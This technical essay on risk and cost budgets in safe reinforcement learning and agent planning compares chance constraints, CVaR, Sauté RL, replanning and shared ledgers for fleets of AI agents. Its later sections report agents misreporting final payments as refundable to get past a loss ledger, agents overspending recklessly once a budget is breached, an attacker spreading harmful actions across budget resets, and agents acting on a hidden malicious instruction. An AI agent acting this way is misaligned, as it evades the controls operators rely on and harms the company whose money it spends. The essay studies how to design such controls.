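If $g=0.5$, $n=1$ and the normal reward is 0.02 per step, the robot should accept a chance of contact of at most about 0.1 per cent with 500 steps to go, and nearly 10 per cent with five steps to go.

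A different approach is to rule out actions before the agent can overspend. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate the smallest amount of budget the agent could expect to use after each possible action, and forbid every action for which this estimate exceeds the remaining budget. As the budget runs down, the agent may take only actions that let it finish with little further expected use. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget for every action, no action is permitted.

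Brahmanage and Kumar note that subtracting each cost from the budget enforces the limit when outcomes are certain but not when they are random. Suppose the budget is 10 and the first step costs either 0 or 20, with equal chance. The expected cost is 10, so the rule allows the step. An unlucky agent then has $-10$ left and no permitted action. A lucky one still has 10 and may spend it later, which would raise the average cost to 15 and exceed the limit even on average. Brahmanage and Kumar's version for random environments therefore tracks something other than the exact remaining budget.

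### Nothing left to lose

A chance constraint can have the opposite effect and make an agent reckless when its slack is low. Suppose the robot must stay within its budget of 25 in at least 95 per cent of episodes. With a multiplier $\mu$ in place of the constraint, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\mu\,\mathbb{P}(C>25).$$

The multiplier acts as a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget. Once the robot's cost exceeds 25, the probability of a breach is 1 whatever it does next. Its actions can no longer change the penalty, so it maximises reward as though it had no budget.

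It may give up even earlier. Suppose that in 95 per cent of episodes the robot reaches the halfway point with all 25 units left. In the other 5 per cent, bad luck has already cost it 20, leaving 5. The shortcuts ahead contain 40 hazard steps in all, each worth 0.3 in reward:

| Slack at halfway | Reward if it stays within budget | Reward if it crosses everything | Gain from overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
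| 25 | 7.5 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 12 | 10.5 |

The constraint allows the robot to exceed its budget in one episode in 20, and the robot gains most by doing so in the unlucky ones. In those episodes it crosses every hazard and finishes with a cost of 60. Any fine between 4.5 and 10.5 produces this behaviour. The robot abandons the budget with 5 units left because it can do so little with them that keeping to the limit is no longer worthwhile. If the shortcuts contained 400 hazard steps instead of 40, the cost in the unlucky episodes would be 420, and the robot would still satisfy the constraint.

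This can happen only when harm can be repeated. A robot whose first fall ends the run has no chance to become reckless afterwards.

A well-known version of this problem in finance is the value-at-risk limit, which requires an investor to keep the probability of a large loss below a set level. In 2001 the economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro worked out how such an investor would behave. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to avoid a large loss. The worst markets are the most expensive to insure against, so the investor goes without protection there and uses the permitted probability of a large loss. When large losses occur, they are therefore larger than those of an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of the loss instead, so that a larger loss counts for more.

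### Gambling after bad luck

A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average loss in the worst episodes, so further harm still counts after an agent has exceeded its budget. But the agent may become more willing to gamble. With precommitted CVaR, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start to minimise its average loss in, say, the worst tenth of episodes, and keeps to that plan.

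In nine episodes out of ten, the agent reaches a fork having lost 10. In the tenth, bad luck means that it has already lost 35. At the fork it can take a detour, which costs 8 for certain, or a shortcut, which costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. The four possible plans have the following results:

| After a loss of 10 | After a loss of 35 | Average loss in the worst tenth |
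|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 43 |
| detour | shortcut | 40 |
| shortcut | detour | 58.3 |
| shortcut | shortcut | 62.5 |

The best plan is to take the safe detour after good luck and the risky shortcut after bad luck. An unlucky episode is already among the worst tenth, so only the average further loss matters, which is 5 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour. After good luck, the shortcut could turn an ordinary episode into one of the worst. Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan also found that an agent with precommitted CVaR took more risk after bad luck in a simulated gridworld.

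The mathematics shows where the change comes from. CVaR can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr]\right\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost threshold that separates the worst episodes from the rest. Cost below $\nu$ adds no penalty, and each unit above it counts $1/\alpha$ times. An agent just below $\nu$ therefore avoids gambles that might take it over. Once the agent is above $\nu$, every further unit counts the same, so it judges gambles on further cost only by their average.

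Unlike the chance constraint, a CVaR limit still gives an agent beyond $\nu$ a strong reason to avoid harm, because with $\alpha=0.1$ each unit of cost in the worst episodes counts ten times. In lucky episodes, the agent can spend up to $\nu$ without affecting the tail.

### After the budget is gone

A trained agent may overspend even a hard budget, and its behaviour then depends on the penalty. In Sauté RL, once the remaining budget is negative, it stays negative, because costs are never negative. The agent then receives a reward of $-n$ at every remaining step, whatever it does. Driving through a hazard earns the same reward as parking in a safe place, so the agent has no reason to prevent further harm.

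Once its budget runs out, a Sauté agent also has no reason to cause harm, because the penalty replaces the task reward. It is indifferent, so its behavior depends on what it happened to learn before then. An agent with a chance constraint, by contrast, can still earn reward after a breach, so it gains by crossing every hazard on its way. The Sauté agent stops being indifferent if a fall ends the episode, because falling also ends the penalties and is therefore its best option. Subtracting an additional amount for each unit of harm after the budget runs out would give the agent a reason to stop, but that amount would have to outweigh any gain from ending the episode by causing harm.

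In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote "teacher" programs with the desired behaviour for several tasks and trained other agents to imitate them. In the navigation tasks, the teacher plans a path with a small penalty for going near places where it has already incurred cost. Once it has spent more than half its budget, that penalty rises from 0.3 to 1,000 per grid cell. With no budget left, the robot leaves any ground it knows to be costly and then stands still. In a separate grid task, the teacher searches for a hidden goal and always tries a new move when its budget is at the maximum. With no budget left, it waits with 90 per cent probability at each step, but must try a move after waiting twice in a row. The teacher can't sense hazards in advance, and even with its better controllers it exceeded the budget in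 5 to 13 per cent of episodes, depending on the task.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of overspending penalties in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained language-model agents to carry out tasks with simulated apps and to navigate a text-based grid. The agents' budgets limit computing resources, such as turns, tool calls or generated tokens, rather than harm. After every turn, the agent reads how much of its budget remains.

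Telling a model its slack wasn't enough. Before the additional training, the larger model completed only 37 per cent of app tasks within a budget of 36 turns. Lamb and colleagues then compared several reward formulas. Some of them charge for resources even within the budget. In the six shown in the table, a success within the budget earns 1 and a failure within it earns 0, and the formulas differ only in what happens when the agent overspends. The two adjustable penalties, in Rate and Dual, are at their highest settings:

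| Reward | Success, 10% over | Success, 100% over | Success, 200% over | Failure, 200% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.96 |
| Dual | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Gate and Gate-Neg resemble Sauté RL, because nothing the agent does after overspending changes its reward. Rate resembles a chance constraint. It applies a fixed penalty for overspending, but success is still worth 1 more than failure, so an agent that has already overspent should spend as much as it needs to finish. Sigmoid-Gate always gives the agent a reason to limit the overrun, but that reason weakens as the overrun grows. Linear-Mag and Dual give the agent a reason to limit the overrun only up to twice the budget.

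Lamb and colleagues found comparatively small overruns under Gate and Gate-Neg, although one might expect large ones. A likely reason is that the "nothing left to lose" effect requires an agent to still have something to gain, and under either reward it gains nothing by continuing. The result may not carry over to a robot, which can go on causing harm by staying where it is.

Fixed penalties also cause a problem during training. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt exceeds the budget, a fixed penalty lowers all the scores equally, so the agent doesn't learn to exceed it by less. Partly for this reason, Dual adds a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun. Averaged across all budgets, Dual's rate of success within the budget was 2.92 percentage points below that of the best method for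 each budget. The gap was 3.33 points for Gate, 6.00 for Gate-Neg and 7.46 for Rate, though Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's harsh penalty may make an agent hesitate near the limit and fail some tasks it could have finished.

Lamb and colleagues also tried stopping every training run at the limit. This did worse than Gate, which lets the run continue but gives it no reward. Agents apparently learn from seeing what happens after they overspend. Overspending does little harm when the budget counts tokens, but a robot that learned this way in the real world would cause harm. Most of these comparisons used a single training run per method, and no method kept every run within its budget. They conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

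### How far trained agents overspend

Tetteh and Fleming measured how far trained agents overspend in their worst episodes. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, all with a budget of 25. Each algorithm aims to meet an expected-cost limit. PointGoal1 is the task described throughout, PointGoal2 is a more crowded version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press buttons. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the results over one to four training runs:

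| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
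| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Most of these policies exceeded even the limit on average cost. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on PointGoal1 was 47, about twice the 22.87 that Ji and colleagues reported for it. Only CPO met the average limit, but it earned very little reward, and the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes was still 139.

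Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening control, with 38 training runs in all. In one, the agent observed its slack, as in Sauté RL. The slack started at 1 and fell by $c_t/d$ at each step, and the agent received a fixed negative reward once it dropped below zero. They tested this method only on PointGoal1, with one training run for each of four combinations of budget and penalty. Of the other three methods, one switched the agent to reducing danger in states it judged unsafe, another adjusted the multiplier according to recent costs in the tail, and the third had the agent predict the tail of future costs for each action.

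All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalties became stronger, reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so any penalty strong enough to keep it out also stops it from working. The fixed penalty in the slack-based runs leaves an agent indifferent to further harm, but it seems unlikely to explain the failure, since the other approaches had no such penalty and did no better.

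The results were much better on the locomotion tasks, which have a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC kept the average of the worst tenth within 25 in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, four of the five runs stayed within 25 and the other reached 28.3. Simply setting a lower target also worked in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian had averaged 597 in the worst tenth on the HalfCheetah task. When they trained it with a target of 10 instead of 25, in a single run, that average fell to zero, and it still earned a reward of 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC.

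Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes when it can reliably complete the task safely. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within budget and most earned a high reward. On PointButton1, some episodes were both safe and successful, but only 7 per cent stayed within budget. The methods succeeded only on running tasks, so other differences between running and navigating could also explain the results.

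They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting. With two hazards, 94 episodes in 100 stayed within budget, yet the worst ten averaged 116.2, so the six that overspent must have averaged at least 177. OQ-SAC doesn't observe how much budget is left, so it can't respond to running out, even though these totals look like those of an agent that has given up after a breach. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard would produce the same total.

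Kwon and colleagues provide figures for agents that do observe their remaining budget. They compared two methods, Safe AD and A-Lag, both trained to imitate the teacher. A-Lag also raises a penalty on risky actions after each episode that exceeds the budget. The tasks include two in which a simulated body runs under a hidden speed limit:

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overrun when over budget |
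|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 |

On Ant, A-Lag overspent half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the average excess per episode was about the same. These overruns are large relative to the budgets, which ranged from 0 to 15 in both tasks. A third method, a sequence model called CDT, overspent on Ant about as often as Safe AD, but by about 111 each time.

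Episode totals don't show what these agents did when little of the budget was left. An agent may have run too fast for a while before it slowed down, or it may have kept going after its budget reached zero. In these experiments, the remaining-budget signal never goes below zero, so an agent that is 1 unit over budget receives the same signal as one that is 30 over. It can tell these cases apart only from its record of past costs.

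## Replanning, resets and who keeps the account

When a budget counts probabilities, an agent can take a risk without causing harm, and whoever keeps the account must then treat that risk as either spent or returned. Many planning programs keep no account. They plan the next few steps, carry out the first one, and plan again from wherever the agent has ended up, with the limit restored in full. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. It takes far less computation than planning the whole task at once, and it lets a vehicle respond to what it detects on the way.

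*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong on a racetrack with two sharp curves. On the first curve, a car has a 10 per cent chance of crashing at 100 mph and none at 70. On the second, it has a 10 per cent chance at 90 mph and none at 70. No other speeds are available. The driver wants to go as fast as possible with at most a 10 per cent chance of crashing in the whole race.

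The best plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, because the same risk gains 30 mph on the first curve and only 20 on the second. Nine times in ten, the car comes through the first curve intact. The planner then starts again with one curve left and a limit of 10 per cent, so it takes that curve at 90. The true probability of a crash is

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19 .$$

Both plans met the limit when the planner made them, but the race the car drove exceeded it. If the more rewarding curve came second, the planner would save its allowance for it, and the total risk would stay at 10 per cent. Restoring the limit raises the total above 10 per cent when the planner uses its allowance early.

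Survival does return a little of the budget. If the limit for the race is $\Delta$ and the driver runs a risk $p$ on the first curve, the risk $q$ on the second must satisfy $p+(1-p)q\le\Delta$, so

$$q\le\frac{\Delta-p}{1-p}.$$

If $\Delta$ and $p$ are both 10 per cent, none of the budget is left. With a limit of 19 per cent, the driver could run a 10 per cent risk on each curve, although simple subtraction would leave 9 per cent for the second. For small risks the difference hardly matters. A driver who has used half of a 1 per cent limit has 0.5025 per cent left, compared with 0.5 per cent by subtraction.

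Huang and colleagues also show that, in general, a planner can exceed its total risk limit even if each plan stays within its proportional share. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and a total limit of $\alpha$, and the planner looks $N$ steps ahead, so each plan is allowed a risk of $\alpha N/T$. A plan may use its whole share on the next step, and the plan after it may do the same. Over $T$ steps the risk can add up to $\alpha N$, which is $N$ times the limit. With a limit of 1 per cent over 100 steps and plans of ten steps, each plan may use 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a crash can reach about 9.5 per cent.

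### An account that carries over

Their remedy is to carry the balance from one plan to the next. They first restate the limit as an interval risk bound, which has a fixed part and a part that grows with time:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{collision between steps } 0 \text{ and } T)\ \le\ \rho_0+\delta T .$$

A designer sets $\delta$ to zero to limit the risk of a single task, or $\rho_0$ to zero to limit the rate of accidents in continuous operation.

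The account starts at $\rho_0$ and gains $\delta$ at every step. Before each move, the planner looks for a plan whose estimated risk fits within the balance, and it may divide that risk unevenly between steps, as the racing driver did at the corner. The estimate includes the chance of a collision during an emergency stop, in case no acceptable plan exists one step later. The planner then makes the first move and subtracts its risk from the balance, including the risk of the stop, whether or not the vehicle brakes. If the planner finds no plan within the balance, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can and stays put until the planner finds one. Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe, which is a more reasonable assumption in a trailer yard than on a railway crossing. On the racetrack, the account would be empty after the first curve and the car would take the second at 70.

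They tested the method in a simulated trailer yard, where a vehicle had to pass another one turning left at a junction. The limit was a 1 per cent chance of collision per task, and each planner made 1,000 runs:

| Planner | Collision rate | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Restores the limit, cautious predictions | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Restores the limit, optimistic predictions | 1.5% | 23.87 |
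| Carries the account over | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The planner with an account used its full allowance and no more. The evidence against the others is weaker than it looks, because a planner with a true collision rate of exactly 1 per cent would have 15 or more collisions in 1,000 runs about 8 per cent of the time. And the cautious planner that restored its limit was the safest of the four. Huang and colleagues explain that the task contained only one risky encounter, so a planner that restored its limit had little chance to spend it twice. The case against restoring the limit therefore rests on the racetrack and the proof.

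Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a full-size truck, which turned into an aisle while a simulated oncoming truck either turned or went straight. When the other truck turned, the planner used most of its budget at the turning point. They report that the truck stayed within its budget, meaning that the planner's own risk estimates added up to less than the limit. A handful of runs is too few to test whether the actual risk was below such a small limit.

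For the truck, $\rho_0$ was one in 100,000, $\delta$ was one in a million, and the planner replanned 20 times a second. If each replanning counts as a step, the growing part of the bound exceeds the fixed part after half a second, and after an hour the bound permits about a 7 per cent chance of collision. The account also grows while the vehicle stands still, much as a worker's permitted lifetime dose grew with age under older radiation rules. A truck that waits for 1,000 steps gains 0.1 per cent of permitted risk, which it may then use on one manoeuvre.

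### A fresh look can change the plan

The racetrack planner changed its plan because it stopped counting a risk it had chosen to take. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that an agent can change its plan in the same way without having taken any risk. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through a numerical example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

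Picture an agent on its way to one of three regions, where it will stay for good. In expectation, it may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. A coin toss sends it either to region 1 or to a fork, where it chooses between regions 2 and 3:

| Region | Time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $0 |
| 2 | 5% | $10 |
| 3 | 10% | $20 |

At the start, the agent cannot plan to choose region 3, because half of 20 per cent plus half of 10 per cent is 15 per cent, which is over the limit. Region 2 gives exactly 12.5 per cent, so the original plan is to choose that. Now suppose that, after the coin toss, the agent is at the fork. A planner that starts afresh there chooses region 3 instead, because its rate of 10 per cent is within the limit and it earns twice as much.

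Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call a problem time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best at every later stage. Haviv's problem is time-inconsistent. It violates Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of a best plan should itself be the best plan from that point on. Most planning algorithms rely on this principle.

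At the fork, the agent's allowance is smaller because of a region it will never visit. The racetrack has the same structure, with the crash on the first curve as the branch that didn't happen. But unlike Haviv's agent, which had no control over the coin toss, the driver chose to run that risk.

Chong and colleagues restore the principle by changing the limit at the fork. If $w$ is the rate of bad states after the fork, the original limit requires

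$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\,w\le 0.125, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\le 0.05 .$$

They describe the missing 0.075 as spent on the way there. Under the reduced limit, region 2 is the best choice at the fork, as it was at the start. They also prove that the original shadow price applies at every later state. Region 3 earns $10 more than region 2 but raises the rate of bad states by 0.05, so the agent still prefers region 2 at any price above $200 per unit. An agent that keeps its original price follows the plan, but it may abandon the plan if it calculates a new price from a fresh limit.

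The same adjustment can also loosen a limit absurdly. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time in expectation, and will be broke 20 per cent of the time unless they win a lottery. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the expected figure would be only 20.8 per cent even if a winner squandered everything and stayed broke for ever. The limit therefore does not restrict a winner at all, because winning is so rare.

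Haviv preferred to apply the limit to every branch separately. That stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it rules out every plan in Haviv's three-region example, because region 1 breaks the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose constraining only what a decision can affect, so region 1 is ignored at the fork and the agent may choose region 3.

This resolves the inconsistency by replacing the original limit on the total with a limit on each decision. Anyone who relied on 12.5 per cent would face 15. The same reasoning would allow the racetrack driver to take the second curve at 90, because by then the driver can't affect what happened on the first.

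### Holding to the plan or revising it

The best argument for revising comes from an example in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), in which a rover in a cave chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B is clear. The limit on expected damage is 5. Before the rover enters a tunnel, it gets a reading of whether tunnel A is rocky, which is right 80 per cent of the time.

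The best plan at the start is to take tunnel A whatever the reading. The expected damage is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one, so the average is exactly 5. In half of all runs, then, the rover gets a bad reading and still drives into a tunnel that is probably full of rocks, with a safe one beside it. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The plan is within the limit only because expected damage is low in the runs with good readings, which does nothing to reduce the damage in a run with a bad one. Chong and colleagues cite a principle from the mathematician Alexander Shapiro that a decision should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. This supports revising the plan after the reading.

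The argument for keeping to the original plan is that the limit applies to total risk, and a planner that keeps renewing its allowance exceeds that limit even though each of its plans stays within it. Replanning can also reduce the reward. In a simplified version of the cave, the original plan earned 12. A program that started on the same plan but recalculated along the way earned only 6.12, because its first move was worthwhile only if it carried out the rest of the plan. Choosing the safe tunnel at the start would have earned 10.

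To avoid this trap, the economist Robert Strotz suggested in the 1950s that an agent should choose its best present action assuming its later self will not follow the plan. A rover that predicts it will back out after a bad reading should therefore take the safe tunnel from the start. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) develops this approach for similar problems.

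Ho and colleagues build the restriction into the problem instead. At every point, the expected cost of past actions plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. After a bad reading, tunnel A would bring an expected cost of 8, so the rover can't plan to enter it. In the simplified cave, their method earned 10 and never broke the rule. If the cost of an action is its chance of a crash, that chance counts against the limit once the agent acts, even if it survives. The rule would hold the racing driver to 70 on the second curve.

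In their tests, following the stricter rule reduced reward by 2 per cent in one rock-collecting task and by 39 per cent in a larger one, compared with a standard method that constrains only the starting point. Some of the larger loss may be due to their algorithm, which searches big problems slowly. The standard method broke the stricter rule in 36 to 75 per cent of runs, depending on the task.

A planner can also revise its actions freely and still keep its promise about total risk. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, start by observing that a plan's remaining chance of success stays constant on average. On the racetrack, the first plan has a 90 per cent chance of finishing safely. After the first curve, nine cars in ten are certain to finish and the tenth has crashed, so the average chance is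 still 90 per cent.

Their rule is that each new plan must be at least as safe, from the current state onwards, as the rest of the old one. A designer can allow a small loss of safety at each revision, as long as the total loss stays within the limit for the mission. For the driver, the rest of the old plan is to take a curve safely at 70, so the rule excludes a new plan with a 10 per cent risk. The old plan always satisfies the rule, so the planner always has a permitted option. But the rule is lenient after bad luck. If a vehicle drifts into a position from which its old plan has only a 60 per cent chance of success, the new plan only has to match that chance, whereas the emergency stop of Huang and colleagues would halt the vehicle.

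Consistency alone can't decide between these rules. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) prove that almost any plan can count as time-consistent under a suitably chosen measure of later risk, as long as no other plan beats it in every outcome. A designer therefore has to defend the choice of measure on other grounds. The cave and racetrack cases suggest one, since revision made the rover safer and the driver more dangerous. A planner could accept new information about the world without giving itself a new allowance just because it has survived so far.

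### Restarting the budget with each episode

Most safe reinforcement learning methods restore the budget at the start of every episode. Point gets 25 new hazard steps each time the simulator rearranges the floor, and nothing limits the total over the robot's working life. If each episode's budget allowed a 1 per cent chance of falling down an open stairwell, a robot that used it fully would have a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once in 100 episodes.

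The designer also decides where one episode ends and the next begins. Splitting a shift into twice as many episodes, each with the same budget, doubles the total permitted harm while the stated limit stays the same. An overall account would prevent this, but it would need an owner that remains in place across episodes, such as the robot's operator.

### One limit for many agents

Budgets for separate agents add up in the same way. Ten robots on one warehouse floor, each with a budget of 25, may together spend 250 steps where people walk. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) study this problem in fleets of AI agents that can buy goods, delete data or move money. They measure each action by the loss that would remain after every attempt to undo it.

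Their main example is a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. On a normal day the agents buy at different times and stay within that limit. Then a supplier's price jumps, and buying immediately makes sense for every agent. When the software checked only individual orders and each agent's rate of buying, it approved every purchase. Together, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

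The excess grew with the fleet. Ten agents stayed within the limit, 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7, and 1,000 by a factor of 48. The last figure is so high mostly because the company's limit stayed the same while the number of agents rose twentyfold, but it still shows the risk of adding agents without changing the checks.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared ledger that the agents can't alter. Before an action takes effect, the system estimates its unrecoverable loss and reserves that amount in the accounts of the agent, its team and the company. If any of the three would exceed its limit, the system refuses the action. With the ledger, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, and losses settled at about half of it at every fleet size. When the fleet was instead stopped only after losses had appeared, losses slightly exceeded the limit even with instant information, and reached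 2.2 times the limit when the information was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted.

A shared account creates a race to spend it. The ledger admitted only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush, but these used up the budget, so routine orders had to wait for the next period. When one team behaved badly, another completed only 48 per cent of its work, compared with 89 per cent when each team had its own limit. Resets remained a weakness here too, as an attacker who spread a series of harmful actions over three budget periods got 72 per cent of them through.

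Setting the right charge for each action is harder. When the ledger charged half the correct amount, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32 per cent of runs, and the accounts didn't show it. When it charged four times too much, only 5 per cent of the proposed spending went ahead, but the operator could see that something was wrong. Agents that passed off final payments as refundable broke the limit in 77 per cent of runs. To guard against this, the design has a trusted registry classify each action and applies the highest matching charge to anything it doesn't recognise.

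Prices that are accurate for each action can also understate the risk to the whole fleet. The company normally recovered an average of 75 per cent of a purchase. When the event that set off the rush also cut recovery to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs while the ledger showed no problem. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the rush's length, 39 per cent of runs still exceeded the limit, and with twice that delay, raising prices did not help.

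Shared causes like this don't seem rare. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public test records in which agents working on different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction hidden in material they had to read. On average, 84 per cent of the agents carried out the same outside action in response.

The ledger's charging rule can also miss harms that are rare and severe. It charges each action its 95th-percentile loss, so an action with a 4 per cent chance of losing $100,000 is charged nothing, and the ledger would admit any number of them. Fifty such actions, if independent, have an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this measure doesn't add up properly across actions and mention expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, as one that does this better. Charging each action the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes would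 raise the charge in this example from zero to $80,000.

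## Limits on each step compared with limits on the total

However carefully someone keeps the account, a budget for the total leaves the agent free to choose how much harm to risk at any one moment. A designer who wants to control that can set a per-step limit, which requires the cost of every single step to stay at or below a threshold $\tau$:

$$c_t\le\tau \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

A forbidden-state limit names certain states, such as lying at the bottom of a stairwell, and requires the agent never to enter them. An anytime limit applies to the running total. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the requirement that, with probability one,

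$$c_0+c_1+\dots+c_t\le d \quad\text{for every step } t.$$

Under a per-step limit, a low-risk step can't make up for a high-risk one. Suppose a task has ten steps, a per-step limit of 0.1 and a total limit of 1. If one step has a risk of 0.9 and the others have none, the total is within its limit, but that one step is 0.8 over. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, measure safety by adding up only these excesses, so steps below the limit don't offset them. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, do the same. A per-step limit of $\tau$ is therefore equivalent to a budget of zero for the total excess above $\tau$.

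### Which limit implies which

If each of $T$ steps has a cost of at most $d/T$, the total is at most $d$. But an agent can stay within the total even if one step's cost is far above $d/T$. When costs are discounted by a factor $\gamma$, limiting each step to $(1-\gamma)d$ keeps the discounted total within $d$, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. *MDPO* (2026) applies the same limit to the expected value of an episode's highest single-step cost, which is enough to keep the expected discounted total within $d$. For a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.25 per step. This is ten times $d/T$ for 1,000 steps, so the undiscounted total can still exceed 25.

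A total limit can also be written as a per-step limit whose threshold changes. Wachi and colleagues prove that, when costs are never negative, keeping the total within $d$ is the same as keeping each step's cost within the budget that remains. They therefore treat per-step limits with variable thresholds as the more general form. But the conversion adds no protection against concentrated harm, because the threshold starts at $d$ and the first step may use the whole budget.

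An anytime limit is the same as a hard budget as long as costs are never negative, since the running total then peaks at the end. The two differ when an agent can earn back some of its budget. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car that refuels. If the tank holds 50 litres and the car burns 60 on a trip but takes on 40 at a station, its net use is 20. A limit on the final total allows this trip even if the car needs 55 litres to reach the station, but an anytime limit rules it out.

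A forbidden-state limit is a budget of zero with a cost of 1 for each visit. At zero, the average and hard readings are the same, because nonnegative costs average zero only if every cost is zero. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, prefer this form to an average because some violations have "no statistical remedy". However, Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with a total limit near zero often stop improving or still exceed it. Such a limit is hard to learn because thousands of steps offer many chances for a violation, and an episode's total doesn't identify the action that caused it.

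Some limits that apply to each step still average across episodes. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes one such limit, on the expected cost at each step. If that limit is 0.025, the robot Point could drive in hazards for all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and avoid them in the rest. Its expected cost would be 0.025 at every step, but each bad episode would have a total cost of 1,000.

### A small risk many times, or a large one once

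Suppose a robot may run at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident at each step. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one accident in 1,000 steps is

$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5 per cent. Over 10,000 steps it is 63 per cent. The per-step limit is the same in both cases, so it promises little unless the designer also fixes how long the robot works.

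A total limit of 10 per cent caps the overall risk but allows a single step to carry all of it. That step would be 1,000 times as risky as the per-step limit allows.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) turn a limit on the whole episode into an allowance for each step. To keep the chance of ever leaving a safe region below 10 per cent over 1,000 steps, they add 0.0001 to the agent's balance for each safe step and subtract 0.9999 for each unsafe one. The average balance must not be negative, which allows one unsafe step in every ten episodes. Because safe steps offset unsafe ones, this is still a limit on the total.

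Meeting the replacement limit is sufficient but not necessary for meeting the original one. Under the replacement limit, an agent that stays outside the safe region for 100 steps whenever it leaves is allowed to leave in only one episode in 1,000, although the original limit would have allowed one in ten.

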